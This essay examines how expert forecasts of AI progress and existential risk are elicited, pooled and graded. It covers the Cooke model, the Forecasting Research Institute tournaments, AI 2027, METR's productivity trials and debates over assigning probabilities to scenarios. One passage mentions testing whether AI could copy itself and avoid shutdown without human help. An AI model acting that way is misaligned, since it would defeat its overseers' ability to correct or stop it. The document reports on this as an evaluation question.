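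Suppose two experts, Anna and Ben, each give a median and a 90% range for 20 test quantities. About two true values should fall outside each expert's ranges, but Anna misses four and Ben misses eight. For both experts, the misses are split evenly between too high and too low, and the other values are split evenly around the medians. The usual statistical test then gives Anna a calibration score of about 0.62 and Ben about 0.006. Ben's ranges are narrower, so his information score is 2 and Anna's is 1. Multiplying each expert's two scores gives 0.62 for Anna and 0.012 for Ben, so Anna gets 98% of the weight, or all of it with a cutoff of 0.05.

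By design, an expert cannot make up for poor calibration by giving narrow ranges, because information scores change much more slowly than calibration scores, as *Attribution of global foodborne disease to specific foods*, a World Health Organization study that used the method, explains. An optimisation chooses the cutoff that gives the pooled answers the best combined score on the test questions.

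Colson and Cooke's *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* examined 33 applications of the model from 2006 to March 2015. Fewer than a third of the experts were statistically accurate, which supports Cooke's case for testing them. Combined answers that weighted experts by their performance were better calibrated and more informative overall than those that weighted experts equally.

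Part of that advantage is automatic if the same questions both set the weights and test the result. A fairer comparison sets the weights on most of the test questions, such as 80%, and scores the pooled answers on the rest. Performance weights still beat equal weights overall in these comparisons, although their calibration was worse than on the questions used to set them. Cooke (2013) notes in *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model* that various researchers have tried such splits since the data appeared in 2008. The size of each part matters because weights set on few questions are mostly noise, and scoring on few questions makes it hard to tell good weights from bad ones.

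Critics have other grounds for preferring equal weights. Panels often have only ten or so test questions, and one expert can end up with all the weight, which loses the benefit of averaging. Nearly all the evidence from real panels also comes from people who use Cooke's method. Lichtendahl and colleagues quote a 1993 finding that simple averages of forecasts seem to do at least as well as more elaborate methods. Still, the tests on held-out questions favour performance weights when the test questions closely resemble the real ones.

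That condition is hard to meet for AI's long-run future. One of Cooke's earliest studies found that experts' performance on general-knowledge questions did not predict their performance in their own field. For AI, the closest questions with known answers are about things like benchmark scores, which someone can learn to predict by following trends carefully. Estimating the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 also requires judging what goals AI systems will develop and how governments will respond, and no questions with known answers test that judgement. Some of the deepest disagreements about AI risk are between good short-term forecasters and specialists.

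### Two groups that hardly moved

The Forecasting Research Institute brought such people together for eight weeks in April and May 2023. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project, which had 22 participants. The 11 sceptics were two specialists and nine superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The 11 concerned participants were all specialists, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by members of the effective altruism community. The participants read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

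The main question was the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues defined this as human extinction or a collapse that leaves either fewer than a million people or a world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Little of this small convergence came from the debate. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three attributed the change to the attention AI risk had begun to get from politicians and the public after OpenAI released GPT-4.

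The arithmetic mean of the two final medians is about 10%, and the geometric mean of their odds gives a probability of 1.7%. Neither figure is close to what the typical member of either group believed. Both depend on the organisers' decision to recruit equal numbers. With 15 typical sceptics and seven typical concerned participants, the arithmetic mean would have been about 6%. Weighting people by their forecasting records would probably have moved the result close to the superforecasters' figure, although no one had tested whether those records apply to this question.

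A pooled number also leaves out the points on which the groups agreed. Both thought AI would probably exceed human performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned. The sceptics gave a 30% chance and the concerned a 40% chance to a broader set of bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, which included extinction, the loss of half the population and very low human well-being. The groups differed widely on when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, with a median year of 2045 for the concerned and 2450 for the sceptics.

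Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not seem to explain the gap. Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of it to different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted long theoretical arguments. The concerned group started from the fact that many species died out after humans, who were more intelligent, arrived. In the online discussion of the results, one commenter suggested that the concerned group relied on long arguments because anyone predicting a break with history has to explain why the future will be different. Another replied that this was probably true, but that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that an argument is probably not good enough if it fails to persuade people with proven forecasting records.

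People in projects like this commonly change their views only a little, though total deadlock is uncommon. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had worked with their opponents. About 34% reported a change of belief, 24% reported none, and 41% said it was complicated. Those scholars could often run a joint experiment, whereas the AI groups were arguing about an event that might be decades away.

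The participants therefore looked for cruxes, which are questions that will have an answer by 2030 and should change people's estimates for 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown without human help. For the pair of participants that Rosenberg and colleagues used as typical, learning the answer should narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5 on average. Another informative question was whether the participants' own peers would change their minds. Once most of the questions have answers in 2030, it will be possible to see which group forecast better over seven years. Rosenberg and colleagues leave open how much more to trust that group about 2100.

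## How past expert forecasts about AI turned out

Enough time has passed to score some of the forecasts experts made about AI between 2021 and 2025. Most underestimated how quickly AI systems would improve. Forecasts about the public and governments more often overestimated how quickly they would react.

### The tournament of 2022

The largest collection of expert forecasts about AI comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute held from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats and other risks. They refined their forecasts in teams and could earn money for accurate forecasts and persuasive reasons. Nobody can score forecasts about 2100 yet, so for long-run questions the institute tested paying people for predicting one another's answers.

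The median expert gave human extinction by 2100 a 6% chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 1%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion did not materially move either side. The experts were not a random sample of their fields. Readers discussing the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed out that about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

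The superforecasters and AI experts disagreed about when advanced AI would arrive as well as how dangerous it would be. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports their forecasts for a single system that could pass a two-hour Turing test against determined questioners, answer questions in many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and quickly learn an old Atari game. The median forecast was 2060 among superforecasters and 2046 among AI experts, though only nine AI experts answered. Forecasting closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The superforecasters' answers were also inconsistent. In a follow-up survey, about 26% of them gave AGI at least an even chance of arriving by 2070, but about 38% agreed that it would arrive by the end of 2072.

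By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the average probabilities that each group had given to what actually happened in AI:

| What happened | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
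| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did better on all four outcomes in the table, giving them probabilities between 2.2 and 3.7 times the superforecasters'. If the outcomes were independent, multiplying these ratios would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But the rapid improvement of language models probably caused all four, and counting them as a single surprise favours the experts by only about 2.5 to 1.

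The experts' better forecasts on AI may partly reflect a general optimism about technology. They expected more technical progress than the superforecasters did on both the AI and the climate questions, and were closer to the truth only on AI, where progress was fast. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, whereas the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million. The experts were also further off on the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity. Over all the resolved questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own field were almost equally accurate.

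The typical member of each group did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but still did not beat the trend rule. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The no-change rule would have done badly on the AI benchmarks, so this result mainly shows the risk of ignoring trends.

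### Forecasts made in 2025

A survey that closed in early 2025 gave better results, at least on benchmarks. Its 421 respondents, mostly junior people with some experience in AI, expected unusually fast progress. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the outcomes, including these:

| | Figure given to respondents | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, later updated to 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
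| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55%, later updated to 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Yearly rate of revenue at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technological change as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

Respondents saw a revenue figure that was several months old, but this explains only part of the error. The true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Tripling it, at the high end of what respondents expected, would have given $19.2 billion. Even people who expected AI to transform the world within a decade or so did not expect revenue to grow almost fivefold in one year.

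Todd reached a similar conclusion in October 2026 after comparing 18 months of progress with forecasts by superforecasters, the public, AI experts and company leaders. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined revenue rate of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. Most forecasters expected AI to handle three-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. The forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In AI Impacts' survey of December 2024, the median researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

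Todd's own forecasts were mostly too slow as well. As a member of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, he predicted in 2025 that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. The score was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He gives two reasons. He had placed his forecasts halfway between the slow trend before 2024 and the faster one that followed, but the faster one continued. He had also misread the scale of the tests. When scores on a benchmark grow exponentially, going from 2% to 4% takes as long as going from 10% to 20%, so a low score can rise quickly.

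The phrase "almost everyone" in Todd's title is a little too strong, since the survey respondents had been right about FrontierMath. The period is also short. A single change of trend in 2024 could make every forecast based on the older trend too slow, so the misses are not independent evidence of a lasting bias. Todd chose which forecasts to compare, and the result suits his March 2025 argument that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility. To his credit, he reports his own misses, including the 7% chance he gave AI of solving a Millennium problem by December 2027. He also reports a forecast that may prove too high, of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026, and notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now.

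Grading a different set of forecasts can reverse the verdict. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks the most prominent public predictions about AI. By August 2026 it had settled five and marked four as missed, including predictions that AI would write 90% of code by 2025 and be smarter than any human by the end of that year. Only the prediction of a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad came true. Todd judges company leaders' predictions more favourably because he measures how late they were. He found that what they predicted for the next six months usually took six to 18 months. Grading against a fixed deadline counts every such delay as a miss, even if the event happens soon afterwards.

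A simple count of hits also doesn't show how difficult the predictions were. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has graded 69 of its own one-year predictions from 2018 to 2025 and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Without a probability for each prediction, readers can't tell whether this is a good record, because a forecaster could easily get more hits by making only safe predictions.

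### The scenario AI 2027

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote a detailed story of AI's development from mid-2025 onwards, with dates and numbers that readers could check. They wrote it one period at a time through to the end, then threw the draft away and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, a kind of war game, and on comments from more than 100 people. They first wrote a disastrous ending for the story, then a more hopeful one that starts from roughly the same premises.

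Many readers took the title to mean that the team expected AGI in 2027. In November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely single year, called the mode, and that their medians had been somewhat later. An invented forecast shows how the two can differ:

| Year AGI arrives | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 5% | 5% |
| 2027 | 20% | 25% |
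| 2028 | 15% | 40% |
| 2029 | 10% | 50% |
| Later or never | 50%, thinly spread | 100% |

The most likely single year for AGI (the mode) is 2027, but the chance of AGI by the end of that year is only 25%. The chance reaches 50% at the end of 2029, which is the median. Technology forecasts often have this lopsided shape because a project can be delayed by decades but cannot finish before today. A story built around the mode will therefore usually place events earlier than its writers' medians.

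The team's members also disagreed about the dates, which the story does not show. Eli Lifland's median forecast for when an AI would code better than the best humans was 2030, while the team's model gave December 2028. FutureSearch (2025), a company that helped forecast the dates, expected such coders to take about three times longer than the other forecasters did.

In early 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) scored how fast various quantities had moved relative to the scenario, with 100% meaning the same pace. The overall score was about 65%. The scenario had the best SWE-bench Verified score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it rose only to 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The scenario's leading company was three to nine months ahead of its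 rivals, while the real lead was two months at most.

The overall score depends heavily on how the graders average. They scored 15 predictions, seven of which concerned computing power. Averaging within each category first gives 58% to 66%, while the mean of the individual scores is 75% and the median is 84%. The graders preferred the lower figures because they did not want computing power to dominate. They also had two scores for the length of coding tasks that AI can complete. Progress was 104% of the pace in the central version of their 2025 model, but 66% of the pace in a graph they had published that contained an error.

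AI Futures Project (2026) repeated the exercise in August and put the pace at 70% to 90%. The graders had dropped some old predictions since the previous round, including those for benchmarks in mid-2025, so the rise does not measure how much AI progress accelerated. Revenue, however, had moved further ahead of the scenario. According to Todd, Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year in September 2026, compared with $38 billion for the scenario's largest AI company.

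The scenario's forecasts about people and governments did worse. It predicted that the Chinese government would have merged the country's AI projects by mid-2026, and that the leading American company would be secure against major criminal hackers. Neither seems to have happened. The AI Futures Project says its biggest error was its forecast of public attention to AI, though it suspects that it chose a poor measure. Scoring these forecasts for pace also makes little sense, because an event like the merger has either happened or not.

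The graders were scoring their own work, which is a reason to check the details, but they had published their numbers in advance, so anyone can regrade the work. They use the score to update their forecasts. If progress continues at 75% of the scenario's pace, they expect AI that could replace a leading company's programmers by mid-2027. At 60%, they expect it in early 2028. Both dates assume that the different quantities will progress at roughly the same pace, which they have not done so far.

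Kokotajlo's record goes back further, to a similar scenario he wrote in August 2021 covering the years to 2026. It correctly anticipated AI training runs costing $100 million and models that reason step by step. *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, lists some of its errors. The blog is run by Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*. The scenario predicted American limits on chip exports in 2024 and AI beating people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in 2022. It also predicted a rise in AI propaganda that did not appear. The 2021 scenario is impressive, but people remember it because it did well. Many others wrote about AI's future that year, and somebody was likely to get a lot right.

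### Developers who misjudged their own speed

One of the lowest scores for *AI 2027* was for how much AI speeds up AI research. One of the graders said in a discussion at Second Thoughts that the score was low mostly because the team had lowered its estimate of what the speedup had been at the start of 2025. The team lowered the estimate after METR ran an experiment on programmers.

METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, who worked on 246 real tasks from their own projects between February and June 2025. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. Dubach reports that the developers believed AI had made them 20% faster, but METR (2026) reports that it increased their working time by 19%, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

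The developers were wrong about the direction of AI's present effect on their work, even though they knew the work well and had just done it. Experts who extrapolate from their own sense of how much AI helps them can therefore start from a wrong estimate. However, the trial was small and covered skilled people working on code they already knew.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The returning developers were 18% faster with AI and the new ones 4% faster, but both confidence intervals include zero. METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers declined to take part because they no longer wanted to work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had left out tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could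 finish in two hours but would take 20 without it.

The data contain some evidence of these missing gains. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on tasks where the developers had predicted a large gain before being randomly assigned to work with or without AI. The developers therefore had some ability to predict where AI would help more, even if they had misjudged the overall effect. Nobody can calculate from these data how fast the withheld tasks would have gone.

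This gap in the data matters for forecasts of much larger events. The AI Futures Project now partly bases its dates on the speedup that AI gives programmers. In its simple version, the speedup minus 1 doubles every five months, and AI can replace a leading company's programmers when the speedup reaches 20. If the speedup today is *u*, the waiting time is:

months = 5 × log₂(19/(*u* − 1))

Daniel Kokotajlo estimates a speedup of *u* = 2, which gives about 21 months. A speedup of 1.2, the top of the range he takes from METR's second trial, gives about 33 months. An internal survey at Anthropic in April 2026 averaged 4, which gives about 13 months. The team notes that if employees always exaggerate by a similar amount, one can still estimate from their answers how quickly the speedup is growing. That helps in estimating the five months in the formula but not *u*, and uncertainty about *u* alone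 moves the date by a year and a half.

### From three years to 2035

Nearly all these scores cover forecasts of one to three years, while a scenario for 2035 looks nine years ahead. Even so, a scenario that assumes AI will stay roughly as it is, or that benchmark scores will rise as slowly as they did before 2024, repeats assumptions that have already failed. Scenario writers should probably also treat capability and public reaction separately, because moving every date earlier to correct for past caution would have made the forecasts of public concern and Chinese policy worse.

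Trends are harder to extrapolate over nine years than over one. The AI Futures Project notes that Anthropic's revenue has grown about tenfold a year for several years. Three more years at that rate would take it from $65 billion to $65 trillion, more than half of what the world economy now produces in a year. The growth has to slow, as the project expects. Much of the disagreement about 2035 is about when trends like this one will slow, and a good record of extending them by a year is little help in predicting that.

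The record also does not show whose long-run views to trust. In the 2022 tournament, the correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-run risk was close to zero. In the 2025 survey, respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. One reason may be that people with opposing views of the distant future often make similar forecasts for the next year, so the outcomes give little reason to trust one side over the other. Karger and colleagues found that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run.

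Sarma and colleagues list the shortage of resolved forecasts as one of the field's main weaknesses, and the tournament's next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the AI experts 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1, though only five of them answered. If he does not, the result will be almost no evidence for either group, favouring the superforecasters by 99 to 91.

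## Whether scenarios should carry probabilities

Some writers argue that nobody should attach probabilities to long-run AI scenarios, or at least that governments should ignore those probabilities, because forecasters' short-run records don't settle whose estimates for 2100 to trust. Others reply that anyone who acts on a scenario has already judged how likely it is, and that this judgement is easier to criticise when it is stated as a number.

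### Scenarios without numbers

Kahn and Wack refused to put probabilities on their scenarios. *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?* (Millett, 2009) collects the reasons their followers gave. The followers feared that managers would plan only for the scenario with the highest probability. They also found that teams could agree that a scenario was plausible but rarely agreed on how probable it was.

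A probability is also uninformative when a scenario describes one exact future. *The Scenario Culture* (Wheatcroft, Wynn and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an energy scenario that sets out the price of electricity over time. The real price will almost certainly follow some other path, so the probability of that exact scenario is close to zero. A probability makes more sense when each scenario stands for a range of futures and the ranges together cover every possibility. The story in *AI 2027* has practically no chance of happening exactly as written, but "a company automates most of its AI research before 2030" can have a useful probability.

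Readers may supply their own probabilities when scenarios come without them. In 2014 a manager at National Grid, the British energy network company, said that the company gave its scenarios no probabilities and liked to believe each was equally plausible. Many readers will take this to mean equally probable, and then the probabilities depend on how the writers divided up the future. If four scenarios get 25% each and the writers split one of them into two versions, each of the five gets 20%. The two versions together then get 40%, up from 25% for the original scenario, without any new evidence.

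Experts may not think the scenarios equally likely either. In *Not all carbon dioxide emission scenarios are equally likely*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2019) asked 44 climate specialists to compare possible ranges of emissions in 2100, two at a time, and say how much more likely one was than the other. They turned the comparisons into a probability distribution for each of the 38 specialists whose answers were consistent enough. The specialists disagreed widely, but they clearly did not give every range the same probability.

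Millett has run more than 100 scenario projects, mostly with a method that uses probabilities. In his experience, executives prefer the scenarios they find most interesting, which often reflect wishful thinking, and assigning probabilities makes them consider likely futures they dislike. His company does this kind of work, so he isn't neutral, but he recommends probabilities only where the team has enough time and is comfortable with them. A workshop meant to widen people's thinking can probably do without them, but EDHEC Climate Institute's *How to Assign Probabilities to Climate Scenarios* (2025) points out that investors need them, because pricing an asset means weighting its possible payoffs by their probabilities.

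### The case against extinction probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) make a narrower objection in *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy*. They argue that a government owes people a justification when it restricts what they may do, for example by limiting the release of open AI models, and that no existing estimate of the risk of extinction from AI can provide one. They accept that a one-off event can have a probability, and they don't mind if researchers or companies use such estimates.

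A forecaster might justify an estimate by induction, or counting similar past cases. For AI, people have suggested animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as comparisons. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

Probabilities can also be deduced from a reliable theory. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts, and physics lets them estimate how often much larger ones occur and how large an impact would have to be to cause a global catastrophe. No comparable theory covers AI's future, which depends on technical progress and on how people govern AI.

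The remaining basis for a probability is subjective judgement. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%, and the superforecasters' median was 0.38%. Narayanan and Kapoor read the forecasters' reasons and found mostly the kind of speculation anyone might offer.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's good record is little evidence that their estimates of very small risks are accurate. In their thought experiment, forecasters F and G both know the true probability of every event they are asked about. F always reports it, while G reports 1% whenever it is lower than that, and so greatly exaggerates very small risks. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it takes about a trillion questions to be 95% sure that F will have the better Brier score. It takes about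 100 million with the logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability given to what happened.

These numbers are enormous because the questions mix a few rare events with many ordinary ones. An organiser who asked only about rare events could detect G's exaggeration much sooner. If G gives 1% to each of 300 unrelated events and none of them happens, either G is exaggerating or the forecasts were right and a result with a 5% chance has occurred. The harder problem is that nobody has 300 past events that resemble extinction from AI, which is the objection to induction again.

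Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and the logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigned 0% to an event that then happens. They infer that an unsure forecaster should report the higher end of their range. But as they explain in a footnote, the best answer under such a score is the mean of the range. The mean can be well above the middle of a lopsided range, but it is also the right figure for a bet, as in the earlier lottery example.

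Narayanan and Kapoor set aside the reasons why estimates might be too low, because they put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. Much of the dispute depends on that choice. A reader of the essay replied that uncertainty applies in both directions. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, which is also a judgement of likelihood based on little evidence. They want governments to choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asked whether those policies should also help if the risk is high. I find this reply persuasive, though it doesn't show that any particular restriction is justified.

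Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* defends such numbers more generally. Scott Alexander points out that a 5% chance and a 25% chance of reaching Mars by 2050 are both "unlikely", although a space agency might treat them very differently. He also argues that a probability doesn't have to show how much its author knows. The right probability of heads is 50% for a fair coin, and also for a biased coin when nobody knows which side it favours.

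The coin example also shows that a probability alone doesn't indicate whether more evidence could change it. Someone betting on the biased coin would gain from tossing it a few times first, but would learn nothing useful from test tosses of the fair coin. A government given a probability of 5% likewise needs to know whether more research could change it.

### Separating ignorance from chance

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, proposes reporting ignorance separately. Suppose someone has seen three sides of a die, one with a star and two blank. The other three sides are unknown. Lohn uses two measures of how strongly the evidence points to a star on the next roll:

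- Belief is the share of the evidence in favour. One side out of six certainly has a star, so Belief is 1/6, or 17%.
- Plausibility is whatever the evidence against leaves open. Two sides are certainly blank, so Plausibility is 4/6, or 67%.

The gap between 17% and 67% exists because the person hasn't seen the other three sides, and it would disappear if they did. If asked for a single probability, they might say 1/3, because one of the three visible sides has a star. If they gave each hidden side an even chance of having a star, they would say 5/12, or 42%. The evidence isn't enough to tell which answer is right.

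For an AI catastrophe, Lohn suggests that experts give three numbers that add up to 1: their certainty that it will happen (*C*), their certainty that it won't (*N*) and their ignorance (*I*). Belief is *C* and Plausibility is *C* + *I*. He converts these to a probability by leaving the ignorance out:

probability = *C*/(*C* + *N*)

This could change how people understand the dispute between the sceptics and the concerned group, whose probabilities were about 0.1% and 25%. The sceptics might mean [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the concerned group [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. Both groups would then see equally little evidence for a catastrophe but disagree about how much evidence there is against one. Lohn doesn't claim that they meant this, and nobody asked them. He recommends that policymakers ask, in addition to the usual question, how strong the evidence is for an outcome and how strong the evidence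 is against it.

The answers matter when an analyst combines experts. Suppose one expert is 15% certain of a catastrophe and another is 20% certain. The analyst multiplies each part of one answer by each part of the other. If the rest of both answers means certainty that no catastrophe will happen, the experts contradict each other in this share of the combinations:

0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.20 = 0.29

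Yager's rule counts this conflict as ignorance. Dempster's rule discards it and rescales what remains to add up to 1.

| What the rest of each answer means | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | Either | 32% | 100% |
| "There will be no catastrophe" | Yager | 3% | 32% |
| "There will be no catastrophe" | Dempster | 4.2% | 4.2% |

The same two answers, 15% and 20%, can therefore produce a Belief of 32% or 3%. The 4.2% is lower than either expert's answer because the rule in effect starts from 50%, so both answers count as evidence against a catastrophe. If both experts had started from a base rate of 1% and found separate evidence, Bayes' rule would combine their answers to about 81%. Both rules in the table also assume that the experts are independent, which AI experts often are not.

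Lohn acknowledges that the rules can give paradoxical results and that the inputs are still guesses about something nobody can measure. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly object that the method still expresses feelings as numbers, only with three numbers instead of one. The numbers do show the limits of an expert's knowledge, but a minister couldn't use a Belief of 0.05% and a Plausibility of nearly 100% to decide how much to spend.

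### One decision under three rules

In this invented example, a government can pay £2 billion for backup controls that would protect the power grid from an AI-assisted cyberattack. An attack would cause £100 billion of damage without the backup and £50 billion with it. These are the total costs in billions of pounds:

| | Attack | No attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fund the backup | 52 | 2 |
| Don't fund it | 100 | 0 |

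With a point probability, the government compares average costs. Funding is worthwhile if the chance of an attack is above the break-even probability:

break-even probability = cost of the safeguard/damage it prevents = 2/50 = 4%

At a 10% chance of attack, the average cost is £7 billion with the backup and £10 billion without it, so the government should fund it. Decisions imply probabilities in the sense that a government that accepts these estimates but refuses to fund the backup is acting as if the chance were below 4%. The refusal implies only an upper limit on the probability, and the government might have other reasons for it, such as fairness to those who would pay.

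Suppose the experts will only say that the chance is between 1% and 20%. The backup is worth buying at 20% but not at 1%, so the range doesn't settle whether to buy it. A cautious government would act on the upper end and buy it, while one that puts the burden of proof on those who want to spend would act on the lower end and not buy it.

The worst-regret rule uses no stated probability. Regret is how much more a choice costs than the best choice would have cost in the same scenario. If the government funds the backup and no attack comes, its regret is £2 billion. If it doesn't fund the backup and an attack comes, its regret is £100 billion − £52 billion = £48 billion. Under the rule, the government chooses the option with the smaller worst regret, so it funds the backup. National Grid has used this rule and presented the fact that it doesn't depend on probabilities as an advantage.

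Here are the three methods for other prices of the same backup:

| Cost | Break-even probability | Point estimate of 10% | Range of 1–20% | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £0.4 billion | 0.8% | Fund | Fund | Fund |
| £2 billion | 4% | Fund | Undecided | Fund |
| £8 billion | 16% | Don't fund | Undecided | Fund |
| £15 billion | 30% | Don't fund | Don't fund | Fund |
| £30 billion | 60% | Don't fund | Don't fund | Don't fund |

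All three agree on funding when the cost is below £0.5 billion, because even a 1% chance of an attack then justifies it, and on refusing when the cost is above £25 billion. In a choice like this, with two options and two scenarios, the worst-regret rule always gives the same answer as a point probability of 50%, so the government acts as if an attack were as likely as not, even though it has avoided stating a probability.

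The rule's result also depends on which scenarios are listed. Suppose someone adds one in which no attack comes but a fault in the backup causes a blackout costing £60 billion. The worst regret from funding is now £62 billion, more than the £48 billion from not funding, so the rule favours not funding the £2 billion backup. If the fault has a 0.1% chance, it adds only £0.06 billion to the average cost of funding, and the point estimate still favours funding. An analyst could leave the fault out as too unlikely, but Wheatcroft and colleagues observe that this brings back a judgement of likelihood.

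All of these methods are hard to apply to extinction. If a government counts the loss of every future generation, the damage is so large that the break-even probability is almost zero, and nearly any estimate justifies nearly any cost. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward is reason enough to believe in God. The decision then depends on whether the risk is one in a million or one in a billion, and experts are least able to distinguish between probabilities that small.

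### Plans that can change

Sarma and colleagues would use forecasts to decide which scenarios to prepare for, instead of building a plan around one date. Defence planners prepare for a conflict over Taiwan because it is plausible and would have grave consequences, without first agreeing on its probability. Deciding that a scenario is plausible still requires judging its likelihood, but much more roughly than choosing between 3% and 6%.

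They separate policies that are useful on any timeline, such as building the ability to test AI systems, from those that make sense only if advanced AI comes soon. For the second group, they recommend triggers for reassessment. If AI systems can complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own, or automate more than half of AI research, governments should revise plans that assume slow progress. Sarma and colleagues advise against automatic responses, since AI has already passed professional exams and other striking thresholds without much change in policy, and people dispute what each threshold means. A trigger should therefore start a review. But a review is easy to ignore if nobody has to act on it, so a government would also need to decide in advance who must respond and by when.

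The right trigger depends on the policy. A model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a security problem before anyone sells it, so security measures should start when models demonstrate such abilities. Help for displaced workers can start after job losses are observed, provided the government has already built the programmes to deliver it.

Sarma and colleagues also want forecasters to answer conditional questions, because a government can't tell from a 20% chance of some event whether its policy would change that chance. Experts could estimate the risk with and without the policy. This would also clear up an ambiguity that another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay noticed. Forecasters can estimate the risk from asteroids as if nobody will try to deflect one, but AI exists only because people build it, and developers work on controlling it as part of making a usable product.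 An expert who says 2% may be assuming stronger safeguards than one who says 20%.

In the power grid example, the government could pay for a small trial of the backup and ask experts for both estimates before committing £2 billion. But waiting is also risky, because a backup that takes four years to build would come too late if the trigger gave only two years' warning, and some leaders of AI companies expect AGI within one to four years.

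## Panels of AI models that imitate expert panels

Experts' estimates of AI risk can go out of date whenever a much more capable system appears, and asking the experts again is slow and expensive. According to Lorenz and Fritz, a three-round Delphi study typically takes three to four months, and its experts may each charge several hundred dollars an hour. Lorenz and Fritz had OpenAI's GPT-5.1 repeat the cybercrime workshop that Murray and colleagues had held with human experts. It took five minutes and cost $1.69.

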